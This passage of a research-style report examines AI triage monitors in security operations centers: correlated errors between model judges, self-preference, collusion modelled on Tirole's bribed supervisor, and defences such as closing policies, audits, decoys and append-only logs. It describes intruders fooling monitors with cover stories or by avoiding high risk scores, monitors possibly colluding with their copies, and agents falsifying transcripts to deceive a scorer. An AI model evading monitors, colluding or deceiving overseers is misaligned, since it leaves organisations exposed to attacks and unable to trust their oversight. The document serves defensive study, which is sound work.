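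With the same numbers, the second monitor also misses 68% of the alerts that the first monitor misses (13.6 out of 20), compared with 20% if their errors were independent. This is a rough estimate of how often an intruder who has learned to fool the first monitor by rehearsing on a copy of it would also fool the second, although a story written to fool one model may transfer to another more or less often than an ordinary mistake does.

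Two monitors with nothing in common can still have correlated errors, because some attacks are hard for any monitor to catch. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of easy attacks and 35% of hard ones, and half of the attacks are hard. Even if the errors are independent within each half, 6.25% of attacks get past both monitors, a correlation of about *r* = 0.14. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) traces this argument to Eckhardt and Lee's work on software failures. He adds that models with overlapping training data also treat similar things as normal, so they should fail together more often than difficulty alone would predict.

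### From software versions to language models

Researchers first measured shared errors in ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output, in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this hope with 27 versions of one program. Over a million tests, each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that interest in the method has revived because language models now write programs cheaply. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with coding agents and again found many shared failures.

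*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A SOC that buys monitors from two vendors may get much less variety than it expects.

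The 60% is not a value of *r*. If a triage model can only close or escalate, two models that are both wrong about an alert must give the same answer, so the useful question is how often both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that is closer to this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

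The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to their answers. Without these probabilities, κ equals *r* when there are two possible verdicts and the two monitors are equally accurate. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

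Two studies measured *r* directly for models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two answers was better.

| Study | Judges | Average error rate | Average *r* |
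|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 32% | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models | 34% | 0.20 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three Gemini models | 13% | 0.42 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 8% | 0.56 |

Kohli converts *r* into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). His nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together, so a SOC should not treat a unanimous panel of models as near certainty.

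Hossain and colleagues found that their three most accurate judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this, because good judges will all appear wrong when the key is wrong. If 2% of the key's answers were wrong, this alone would produce a correlation (*r*) of about 0.2 between the errors of two otherwise independent judges with 8% error rates. This would not fully explain the observed correlation of 0.56, but it makes the comparison with less accurate judges harder to interpret.

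Pairing a frontier model with a small open one gave an average *r* of 0.07. If these figures held for attack alerts, two frontier models would both miss about 4.8% of them, while a frontier model and a small one would both miss about 3.6%, even though the small model is wrong four times as often. But if the small model were also wrong on about 34% of harmless alerts, it would escalate roughly 3,400 of every 10,000, so few SOCs could use it this way.

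### Shared misses on security alerts

None of these judges read security alerts. The closest evidence comes from ALERT-BENCH, where Tsegai and colleagues ran five investigation methods on the same 225 attack alerts. All five missed the same 26 alerts and caught the same 32. If their errors had been independent, the published miss rates would have produced only about 9 shared misses and 4 shared catches.

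All five methods used GPT-4.1, so the comparison shows how little variety comes from changing the procedure around one model, but not how much a different model would add. Of the 26 alerts that every method missed, 20 came from the WordPress scan. Two of the 26 had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number, so a monitor reading one of those lines alone could not have told it from a harmless one.

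An adaptive attacker can deliberately cause this last kind of shared error by falsifying a record or writing a cover story that both monitors read. Giving the second monitor a different source of evidence, such as the network log instead of the server log, may therefore reduce *r* more than changing the model would. These studies compared different models and prompts but not different sources of evidence.

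### Leniency towards a model's own output

Many researchers have reported that a language model acting as a judge favours its own answers, a bias called self-preference. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key, and found that the judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

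Some of this apparent self-preference is correlated error. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct regardless of who wrote it, and a similar model is more likely to have written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two effects by comparing how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more than it chose other models' wrong answers. About half of the results from the earlier experiments they repeated remained statistically significant.

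Self-preference therefore occurs in some settings but is smaller than many studies suggested. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, still found self-preference for most pairs of judge and related model after subtracting the preferences of human raters and unrelated judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it was stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own.

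Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related bias when they asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. The models rated an action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an injected instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

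A triage model receives an intruder's typed justification as outside data, so this particular bias should not help the intruder. The bias could affect a triage model that reconsiders its own earlier decision to close an alert in the same conversation, which is another reason to start reviews in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on prepared examples can overstate how well a model monitors itself, because the bias is strongest for actions the model actually took.

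There is little evidence on security decisions. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models grade plans for defending a network on a scale from 1 to 6. They swapped the names on the plans so that each model saw its own name on another model's plan. Over 108 comparisons, the model's own name made no difference on average. Labelling a deliberately poor plan "optimal" raised its average grade from 1.76 to 3.44, which fits the earlier finding that reassuring text can mislead a monitor. Because the swap tested only names, a model might still favour its own style of writing when no name is attached.

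*SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, compared detectors on human-written and machine-written phishing. The detector SecureNet scored 0.78 on the human-written phishing and 0.53 on the machine-written phishing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another detector did slightly better on the machine-written phishing. The comparison did not test whether a model is worse at detecting phishing that it wrote itself.

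In Canale's experiment, flash-lite's cover stories succeeded more often when flash-lite was also the triage model than when Gemini 4 was. This suggests that flash-lite may have been lenient towards its own writing, but it may simply be easier to fool, so the experiment isn't enough to settle the question either.

A better test would have several models write cover stories for the same attacks, then have each model triage all of them. Ghanem proposes a ratio that fits this design, which divides the rate at which a monitor misses flaws from its own model by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. If a monitor dismissed 30% of attacks with stories by its own model and 20% of the others, the ratio would be 1.5. The other monitors would serve as controls, because a model that writes unusually convincing stories should fool them too.

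### When each agent leaves the problem to another

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms someone else. A security operations center whose monitors are all meant to catch attacks can still fail through miscoordination.

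One form of it is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others might act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target and a cost target, but the program could not meet both.

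The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and 35 to 36 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but about 1 to 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

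Team members tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. These differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a named safety lead who could change any part of the program.

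The same thing could happen in a SOC where one model gathers evidence, a second judges the alert and a third reviews closures. The first may rely on the second to notice a gap in the evidence, while the second relies on the third to catch any mistake. A triage system can instead make one role responsible for the whole attack and let it reopen any of the attack's alerts. AIDA's Judge has a narrower role because it decides single alerts. This design is reasonable to try but unproven, since Srinivasan and colleagues did not test triage and used only Claude models.

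### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

Economists studied collusion between monitors and the people they monitor long before AI. The standard model comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in final form in 1986. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch the agent. Output depends on the agent's effort and productivity, but the principal sees only the output. A highly productive agent can therefore reach a normal output with little effort and keep the benefit.

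The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how productive the agent is and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it by claiming to have found nothing. An agent who benefits from the principal's ignorance has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide proof.

In a simplified version, let *G* be the agent's gain if the proof stays hidden, *k* the share of a side payment that is still of use to the supervisor after the cost of keeping it secret, and *w* the reward the principal pays for proof. The most the supervisor can get from a side deal is *kG*, so a deal is possible only if

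kG > w

If the agent gains 100 and secrecy costs 20% of the payment, a reward of 80 is enough to make the deal unprofitable. The principal can also reduce *G*, by giving the agent a contract under which hidden proof is worth less, or reduce *k*, by making side payments harder to arrange. Each of these measures has a drawback. Changing the contract, for example, usually means accepting less effort from the agent in some situations. Tirole concludes more generally that the threat of such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

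Besides hiding proof, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, consider a deal made in advance, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. In alert triage, a monitor hiding proof would close an alert after finding evidence of an attack, while a monitor with a deal in advance would not search for the evidence. The advance deal would be harder to recognise, since triage models already close many alerts after too little searching.

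### Which assumptions fit AI monitors

Tirole's model fits a SOC well in one respect. The organisation uses a triage model because nobody has time to read every alert, so the triage model often has information that the organisation lacks. Other assumptions in Tirole's model fit less well.

| Assumption in the model | Fit with an AI monitor |
|---|---|
| The supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it | Partial: closing an alert hides it, but the SIEM keeps the record, and the model can write a false summary |
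| The principal sets the agent's contract | Poor for an outside intruder, better for the organisation's own AI agents |
| The supervisor wants something the agent can give | Unknown: a model has no obvious use for a payment |
| Both sides can rely on the deal | Poor if every alert goes to a new conversation with no memory |
| The principal knows what each side stands to gain | Poor: nobody can read a model's aims from a contract |

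The model is most useful when an organisation runs both the AI monitor and the AI system being monitored, such as a coding agent. The organisation can then limit what the coding agent would gain from a missed alert, for example by giving it access to fewer systems. The organisation can't limit an outside intruder's gains in this way.

Rewards also differ, because a bonus motivates a human supervisor on the job, while a deployed triage model usually receives no reward for a correct verdict. Training does use rewards, but a scoring formula can favour closing doubtful alerts, as Canale's did. Announcing a larger reward therefore does not ensure that *w* is high enough.

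The model may also understate the danger of using two copies of the same language model. People need a payment and some trust to collude, but two copies might make matching choices without communicating, because each would respond to the situation in the same way. The organisation could not prevent this by making side payments more expensive, because there would be none.

Institutions that fight collusion among people have other tools, including fines, audits and leniency for the first member of a cartel to confess. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that Idowu and colleagues found these tools hard to adapt to AI. It can be hard to determine which system was responsible, and an operator can copy, change or replace a model, so punishment has no lasting target. Harmful collusion can also be hard to distinguish from the useful cooperation a SOC needs when several models respond to the same attack.

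### Evidence for and against collusion

Researchers have produced collusion in simulations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that groups of colluding agents did more harm than isolated ones and that more capable models colluded more effectively. It also acknowledges that the simulated agents had few possible actions, which limits how far the results apply to real systems. Such experiments show that models can work together harmfully when the set-up allows it, but not that a triage model would choose to protect an intruder.

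The 2026 incidents at Hugging Face, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute include no known case of a triage model helping an attacker. At Hugging Face, language-model triage helped expose the intruders. The OpenAI agents that falsified their transcripts were trying to deceive an automated scorer, which they would not have needed to do if they had expected its help. Khullar and colleagues describe collusion between monitors as a hypothesis from earlier work, and think the bias they measured probably has different causes.

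A sceptic can add that an intruder hardly needs a monitor to collude with it, because ordinary mistakes and false explanations already account for the wrongful closures researchers have observed.

But those mistakes would also hide collusion if it occurred. A colluding model could close an alert with the same verdict as a mistaken one and a similar explanation, so an investigator looking at a single missed attack would have little reason to suspect collusion. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that collusion is not yet needed to explain what happens in SOCs, but it is weaker evidence that models would never collude.

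To test whether a monitor's misses come from correlated error alone or also from leniency towards its copies, an organisation can show it the same suspicious activity several times, changing only whether the actor appears to be a person, an unrelated model or a copy of the monitor. Over many cases, correlated error alone should produce the same miss rate for all three actors. If the monitor closes more alerts when the actor appears to be its copy, it is treating that actor leniently, although the result would not show whether it meant to help. A capable model that recognised the test might behave differently during it, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence against collusion than against an unintended bias.

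## Limiting what the model may decide

A security operations center may never learn whether its triage model missed an attack through an ordinary mistake, leniency or collusion. It can still limit the damage with a policy on which alerts the model may close, and text in a log record can't change that policy.

Canale's closing policy allows the model to close an alert only if confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score is below 0.9. He first tested it in his basic set-up, where every alert goes to the model. The policy reduced the number of attacks Flash-lite erased from 17 to 11 of the 39 detected, but raised false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Eleven is still far too many, so his complete pipeline also changes what happens before an alert reaches the model.

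### The complete pipeline, step by step

1. Rules and records of normal behaviour turn events into signals. The rules include exceptions for harmless activity that regularly sets them off, much as a SOC would add over time.
2. Rare and severe signals, such as a program escaping from its isolated environment, go straight to analysts.
3. Software combines the other signals across linked accounts, machines and services. A signal about one of them also adds 40% of its weight to the risk of its neighbours. Anything with more than 150 neighbours does not pass risk on, because it would connect almost everything.
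4. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go to analysts without a call to the model.
5. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. It can close one only by calling it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9, and all others go to analysts.

Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated two-day periods.

| | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Took place | 209 |
| Detected | 127 |
| Reached analysts whatever the model decided | 102 |
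| Depended on the model's verdict | 25 |
| Erased by the model | 0 |

The model also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 of the 395 alerts that showed it attack events, but every attack still had at least one open alert.

Most of the improvement came from the steps before the model. In one of the three periods, Gemini 4 left 37% of all attacks in the queue when it received alerts from the simpler detectors, and 67% when the detectors used tuned rules and linked accounts and machines. There were 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. The closing policy had a smaller effect. Without it, Gemini 4 would have erased four attacks over the three periods and left 2.5 fewer false alarms a day.

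The choice of model still matters. In the same position, flash-lite erased one of the 25 attacks. Canale's small Qwen model, which always stated a confidence of 0.9 and so always met the requirement, erased 15. After a second round of supervised training, it erased none but left 10.2 false alarms a day.

### How much the zeros prove

Zero erased attacks out of 25 does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the model erases each attack independently with probability *p*, it erases none of *n* attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

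p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 attacks, *p* is about 11%, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere up to that level.

New data soon showed that the rate was above zero. After fixing the design, Canale generated three more periods. In these, the pipeline detected about 128 of 216 attacks, and Gemini 4 erased four of them.

The test against an adaptive attacker was smaller still. Only 8 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had an attacker-written field in any alert the model judged. Flash-lite targeted seven of these. For each one, it wrote a cover story into every field the attacker controlled, saw the verdict on one alert, and revised the story over up to four rounds. It succeeded only if the pipeline closed every alert from the attack. It failed on all seven, although in two of them Gemini 4 closed the alert whose verdict flash-lite saw. The eighth attack had a single alert,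 which Gemini 4 kept open in the main run but closed when Canale scored it again without any added text.

With seven attacks, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 35%. Even at that rate, the attacker would have erased only about 2% of all detected attacks, because so few depended on the model and also contained the attacker's text. But this assumes the attacker does not choose the attack with the policy in mind. An attacker who knew the policy could favor attacks that produce only moderate risk scores, which would remove most of the protection from the first four steps.

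### Why the intruder needs every alert closed

In the example of the stolen account, suppose the night login is a signal about the engineer's account, while the unfamiliar program and the outgoing transfer are signals about the database server. Each signal has a weight of 0.6, and earlier logins already link the account and the server. After all three signals, the server's risk is 0.88 and the account's is 0.77, so both pass the alert threshold of 0.7. Without the link, the account's risk would have stayed at 0.6, and only the server's would have triggered an alert.

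The intruder now has to get two alerts closed. One more signal of the same weight about the server would raise the server's risk to 0.95, and the resulting alert would go to an analyst whatever the intruder had typed.

Passing risk between neighbouring alerts does not create new evidence, however. If the model sees the same typed reason for emergency access in both alerts, one convincing story might lead it to close both. The protection is strongest when an alert rests on records the intruder did not write, such as the network equipment's log of the transfer. In both cases where Canale's attacker got its target alert closed, another alert that the attacker's text could not reach still flagged the attack.

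This protection creates more work. The pipeline opened an average of 4.3 files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 when the software did not link alerts. All alerts on one account or machine within 24 hours counted as one file. A SOC could merge the files for analysts to read. But if it merged them before triage and let the model close the whole incident with one verdict, the intruder would again need to fool the model only once.

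### Where the design fails

A policy on closing alerts can't help with an attack that raises no alert, and the detectors missed 82 of the 209 attacks. They found only 14 of the 81 attacks (17%) from ten types that Canale had added after tuning the rules, compared with 113 of 128 (88%) from the types the rules were tuned on. A SOC that tested only the types its rules were tuned on would greatly overestimate its protection.

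Some of the missed attacks copied large amounts of data and appeared in only one log. Canale later added records of how much each account normally reads from each database table at each hour, and similar records for other transfers. In a separate set of tests, the pipeline then found 29 of 39 such attacks without raising more false alarms. He wrote these additions after seeing what the pipeline had missed, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

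The design also needs several sources of evidence. Canale tried his detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including records of attacks by authorised testers. With only login records and no tables of who owned which device, the detectors found the testers' activity just once within a realistic limit on the number of alerts.

Missing identity records cause problems even when the other logs are complete. Without the list of devices, the software can't link a laptop to its engineer, so it splits the evidence between them. False alarms rose by 64% when Canale removed this list from one of his simpler detectors.

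Losing sensors is more serious. When he removed the logs of running programs and their network connections, the share of attacks found by linking accounts and machines fell from 78% to 28%. An intruder who switched off these sensors on every machine would cause a similar drop, though the sudden loss of data might reveal the intrusion. A compromised sensor that kept reporting normal activity would be harder to notice, and the closing policy would then use a risk score calculated from false records.

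### Looking up the intruder's claims

A SOC can make cover stories less useful by having ordinary software check them. Elastic Security Labs' *Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar approach in the software company Elastic's own SOC. Before a model sees an alert, up to 16 fixed queries search device lists and login records for known harmless explanations, so the wording of a typed justification can't affect the result. For example, one query closes an alert if the same internet address had a low-risk login in the previous 24 hours.

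An intruder may still pass such a check. Someone working through the engineer's own laptop, or from an office where many people share one internet address, could pass because of the engineer's legitimate login. Fixed rules that close alerts therefore need testing against attackers too.

For the remaining alerts, Elastic's software collects information from more than 20 sources before a model gives its verdict. This avoids one weakness of the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' tests, which chose their own searches and often closed alerts after finding nothing. But Elastic then closes any alert that the model calls a false positive with "high" confidence. The account describes no separate risk limit like Canale's. It reports that triage time fell from 30 minutes to under 3, but gives no rate of wrongly closed alerts.

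A stricter closing policy could also use the lookup results. If the typed reason cites a ticket that does not exist, or the ticket system does not respond, the policy could send the alert to an analyst regardless of the model's conclusion.

### Keeping records the intruder cannot change

Such checks are only as reliable as the records they use. An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If the database server immediately sends its records to an append-only log with separate administrators, an intruder who later takes over the server can't erase the record of the earlier login.

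The log preserves false records just as well as true ones, so it does not help once the intruder controls what the sensor reports. It also doesn't stop an intruder from reading the records. Judging by Canale's evidence, it would also be useful to log the model's own work, because most of his attacker's failed stories made the model call the activity malicious. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests logging the full input and output of language models because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failures can reveal an attack early.

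### Decoys with no legitimate use

A decoy is a fake password, file or server that nobody has an honest reason to touch. If the intruder finds a fake administrator password on the engineer's laptop and tries it, the alert has few innocent explanations, and a maintenance ticket would not explain it. A closing policy should therefore never let the model close an alert from a decoy.

Decoys might have worked well in the cyber-range contests, where attackers repeatedly took over a management platform through its default password. A decoy platform with the same password could have raised an alert at the first login. The researchers did not try this, and a capable attacker might recognise the decoy or find the real platform first.

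The NCSC has run trials of decoys with British organisations. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results but also a risk of a false sense of security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations prefer to keep their decoys secret, although evidence suggests that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses them.

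Decoys can also reveal that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gave agents fake tools with names such as "export all user data", planted fake passwords, and checked whether the agents sent money or messages only to approved recipients. These measures caught 117 of the 129 successful prompt injections against GPT-4o mini and all 125 against GPT-5 mini. They raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs with GPT-4o mini. Most of the detections came from the recipient checks, not the decoys.

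The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence. The defence detected every successful attack on the two OpenAI models but missed 7 of 41 on two open models. Some injected texts warned the agent that a particular tool was a trap, but agents still called the fake tools 87 times.

AgentShield would be much less useful against a cover story. A triage model that accepts a false explanation closes the alert, which is part of its normal job and does not require using a fake tool or contacting an unapproved recipient.

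### Random audits of closed alerts

Analysts can also review a random sample of the alerts that the model has closed. If an attack triggers ten alerts, the model closes them all, and analysts review 5% of closures, the chance that they review at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Share of closures reviewed | Attack left 1 closed alert | 3 closed alerts | 10 closed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
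| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |

The reviewer also has to recognise the attack. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts recognised 83% of the planted attacks without AI, but only 54% when they saw the agent's false verdict. At these rates, the 40% would fall to about 35% without the verdict and 24% with it.

The time an audit takes depends on how many alerts the model closes. If Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA closed 9,873 of 10,000 alerts, a 5% audit would cover 494 of them and take 74 to 148 hours at 9 to 18 minutes each, far longer than examining the 127 alerts it escalated. In Canale's complete pipeline, the model closed only about 38 alerts a day, so a 5% audit would add about two reviews a day.

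A clean audit is also weak evidence that the model missed nothing. Even if none of the 494 reviewed alerts came from an attack, up to about 0.6% of all closures could be wrong at the same 95% confidence level, or about 60 alerts from real attacks.

Software could flag closures for which the model cited a record containing attacker-written text, so that analysts could audit them more often. If these made up a tenth of closures, analysts could review half of them in the time a 5% random audit of all closures would take. An attack that left only one such alert would then have a 50% chance of review instead of 5%. The SOC would still need to audit a small random sample of the rest, because an intruder could otherwise avoid review by leaving no text. Canale did not test either kind of audit.

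### Automatic response

A model that is allowed to close alerts should not automatically be allowed to respond to them, because closing an alert about a real attack and locking out an innocent engineer are different mistakes. Canale compared human responses with automatic ones in a separate simulation with 73 attacks, using verdicts from his basic set-up.

| | A person reviews every alert | The model's verdicts take effect automatically |
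|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

In the automatic version, the system immediately isolated the account or machine if the model classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model classified as benign, and a person reviewed the rest. Automatic response was much faster but contained only about half as many attacks. The two median times cover different sets of attacks, and the model may have acted mainly on the easier ones.

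The model probably lost most of the missing attacks by closing their alerts, not by acting too quickly on others. A SOC could let the model isolate machines but not close alerts. This would keep some of the speed and lose fewer attacks, but analysts would have far more than six reviews a day. Canale did not test this combination.

Two of the 16 automatic actions a day targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with a real incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this only to 1.3 of 14 actions a day.

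An attacker may also try to cause such mistakes on purpose. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits what an attacker could achieve this way. Its model can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user. The model names the action and the target, and ordinary software checks both before filling in a prepared command. The model therefore can't run a command that an attacker has written into a log.

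The attacker can still influence which permitted action the model chooses and what it targets. If a false record led the model to block the company's own payment system, a format check would not catch the error, because the address would have the correct format. A list of systems the model may never block would help, as would ending every block automatically after a fixed time. Koutidis and colleagues already limit how many actions the system can take at once and how often it can act on the same target.

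A wrong response can do more harm in factories and power stations, where it could stop a machine or disconnect a safety sensor. Koutidis and colleagues cite guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that limits automated containment in industrial systems to actions that operators have approved.

### What official guidance recommends

The UK's NCSC supports the basic idea of a closing policy. In an article for the agency, David C argues that developers should expect some prompt injections to succeed and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk.

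He also recommends a simple rule from a discussion between two developers that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Applied strictly, this would stop a triage model from closing any alert that contained an intruder's text, since an intruder has no right to close alerts. Canale's policy is more permissive and lets the model close such an alert if its risk is below 0.9. The strict rule would be safer, but it would save much less work because many harmless alerts also contain text that an attacker could have written.

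The Australian Signals Directorate's broader guide, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), advises limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The UK's NCSC co-wrote the guide, according to *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* from New Zealand's NCSC. The guide also advises organisations to check AI output against evidence and protect detection logs from tampering. Under this advice, a model might quarantine a suspicious file but should not delete it.

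The guide does not explain how to classify the closing of an alert. Closing an alert can be irreversible in practice. An analyst can reopen it in seconds, but has no reason to if nobody knows that it came from an attack, and any stolen records can't be recovered later. A SOC should therefore treat closing an alert as a high-impact action unless another alert or an audit is likely to expose the mistake.

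In one of the guide's examples, a SOC gradually gains confidence in its AI platform's ability to suppress false alarms. Experience with ordinary alerts does not justify trusting the platform against an adaptive attacker, but elsewhere the guide recommends testing tools under malicious activity and planning for their failure.

The NCSC's more recent advice covers AI agents in general. In August 2026, after several incidents with such agents, it recommended isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access, while formal guidance was still in preparation (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should be able to shut an agent down in an emergency. A SOC that shut down its triage model would need a plan for handling the alerts. At AIDA's rates, its analysts would go from 127 alerts to all 10,000, so they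 might have to start with decoys and the highest risk scores.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile includes a section on using AI for defence. The draft stresses human oversight there, according to the National Law Review. The profile was still a draft in August 2026, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) reported on an earlier workshop in *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*.

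The Australian guide sets no maximum rate of wrongful closures and no minimum share of closures to audit, so for now each SOC has to choose these limits itself. They should depend on what the model can close and on how many of an attack's alerts would still reach a person if the intruder misled the model.
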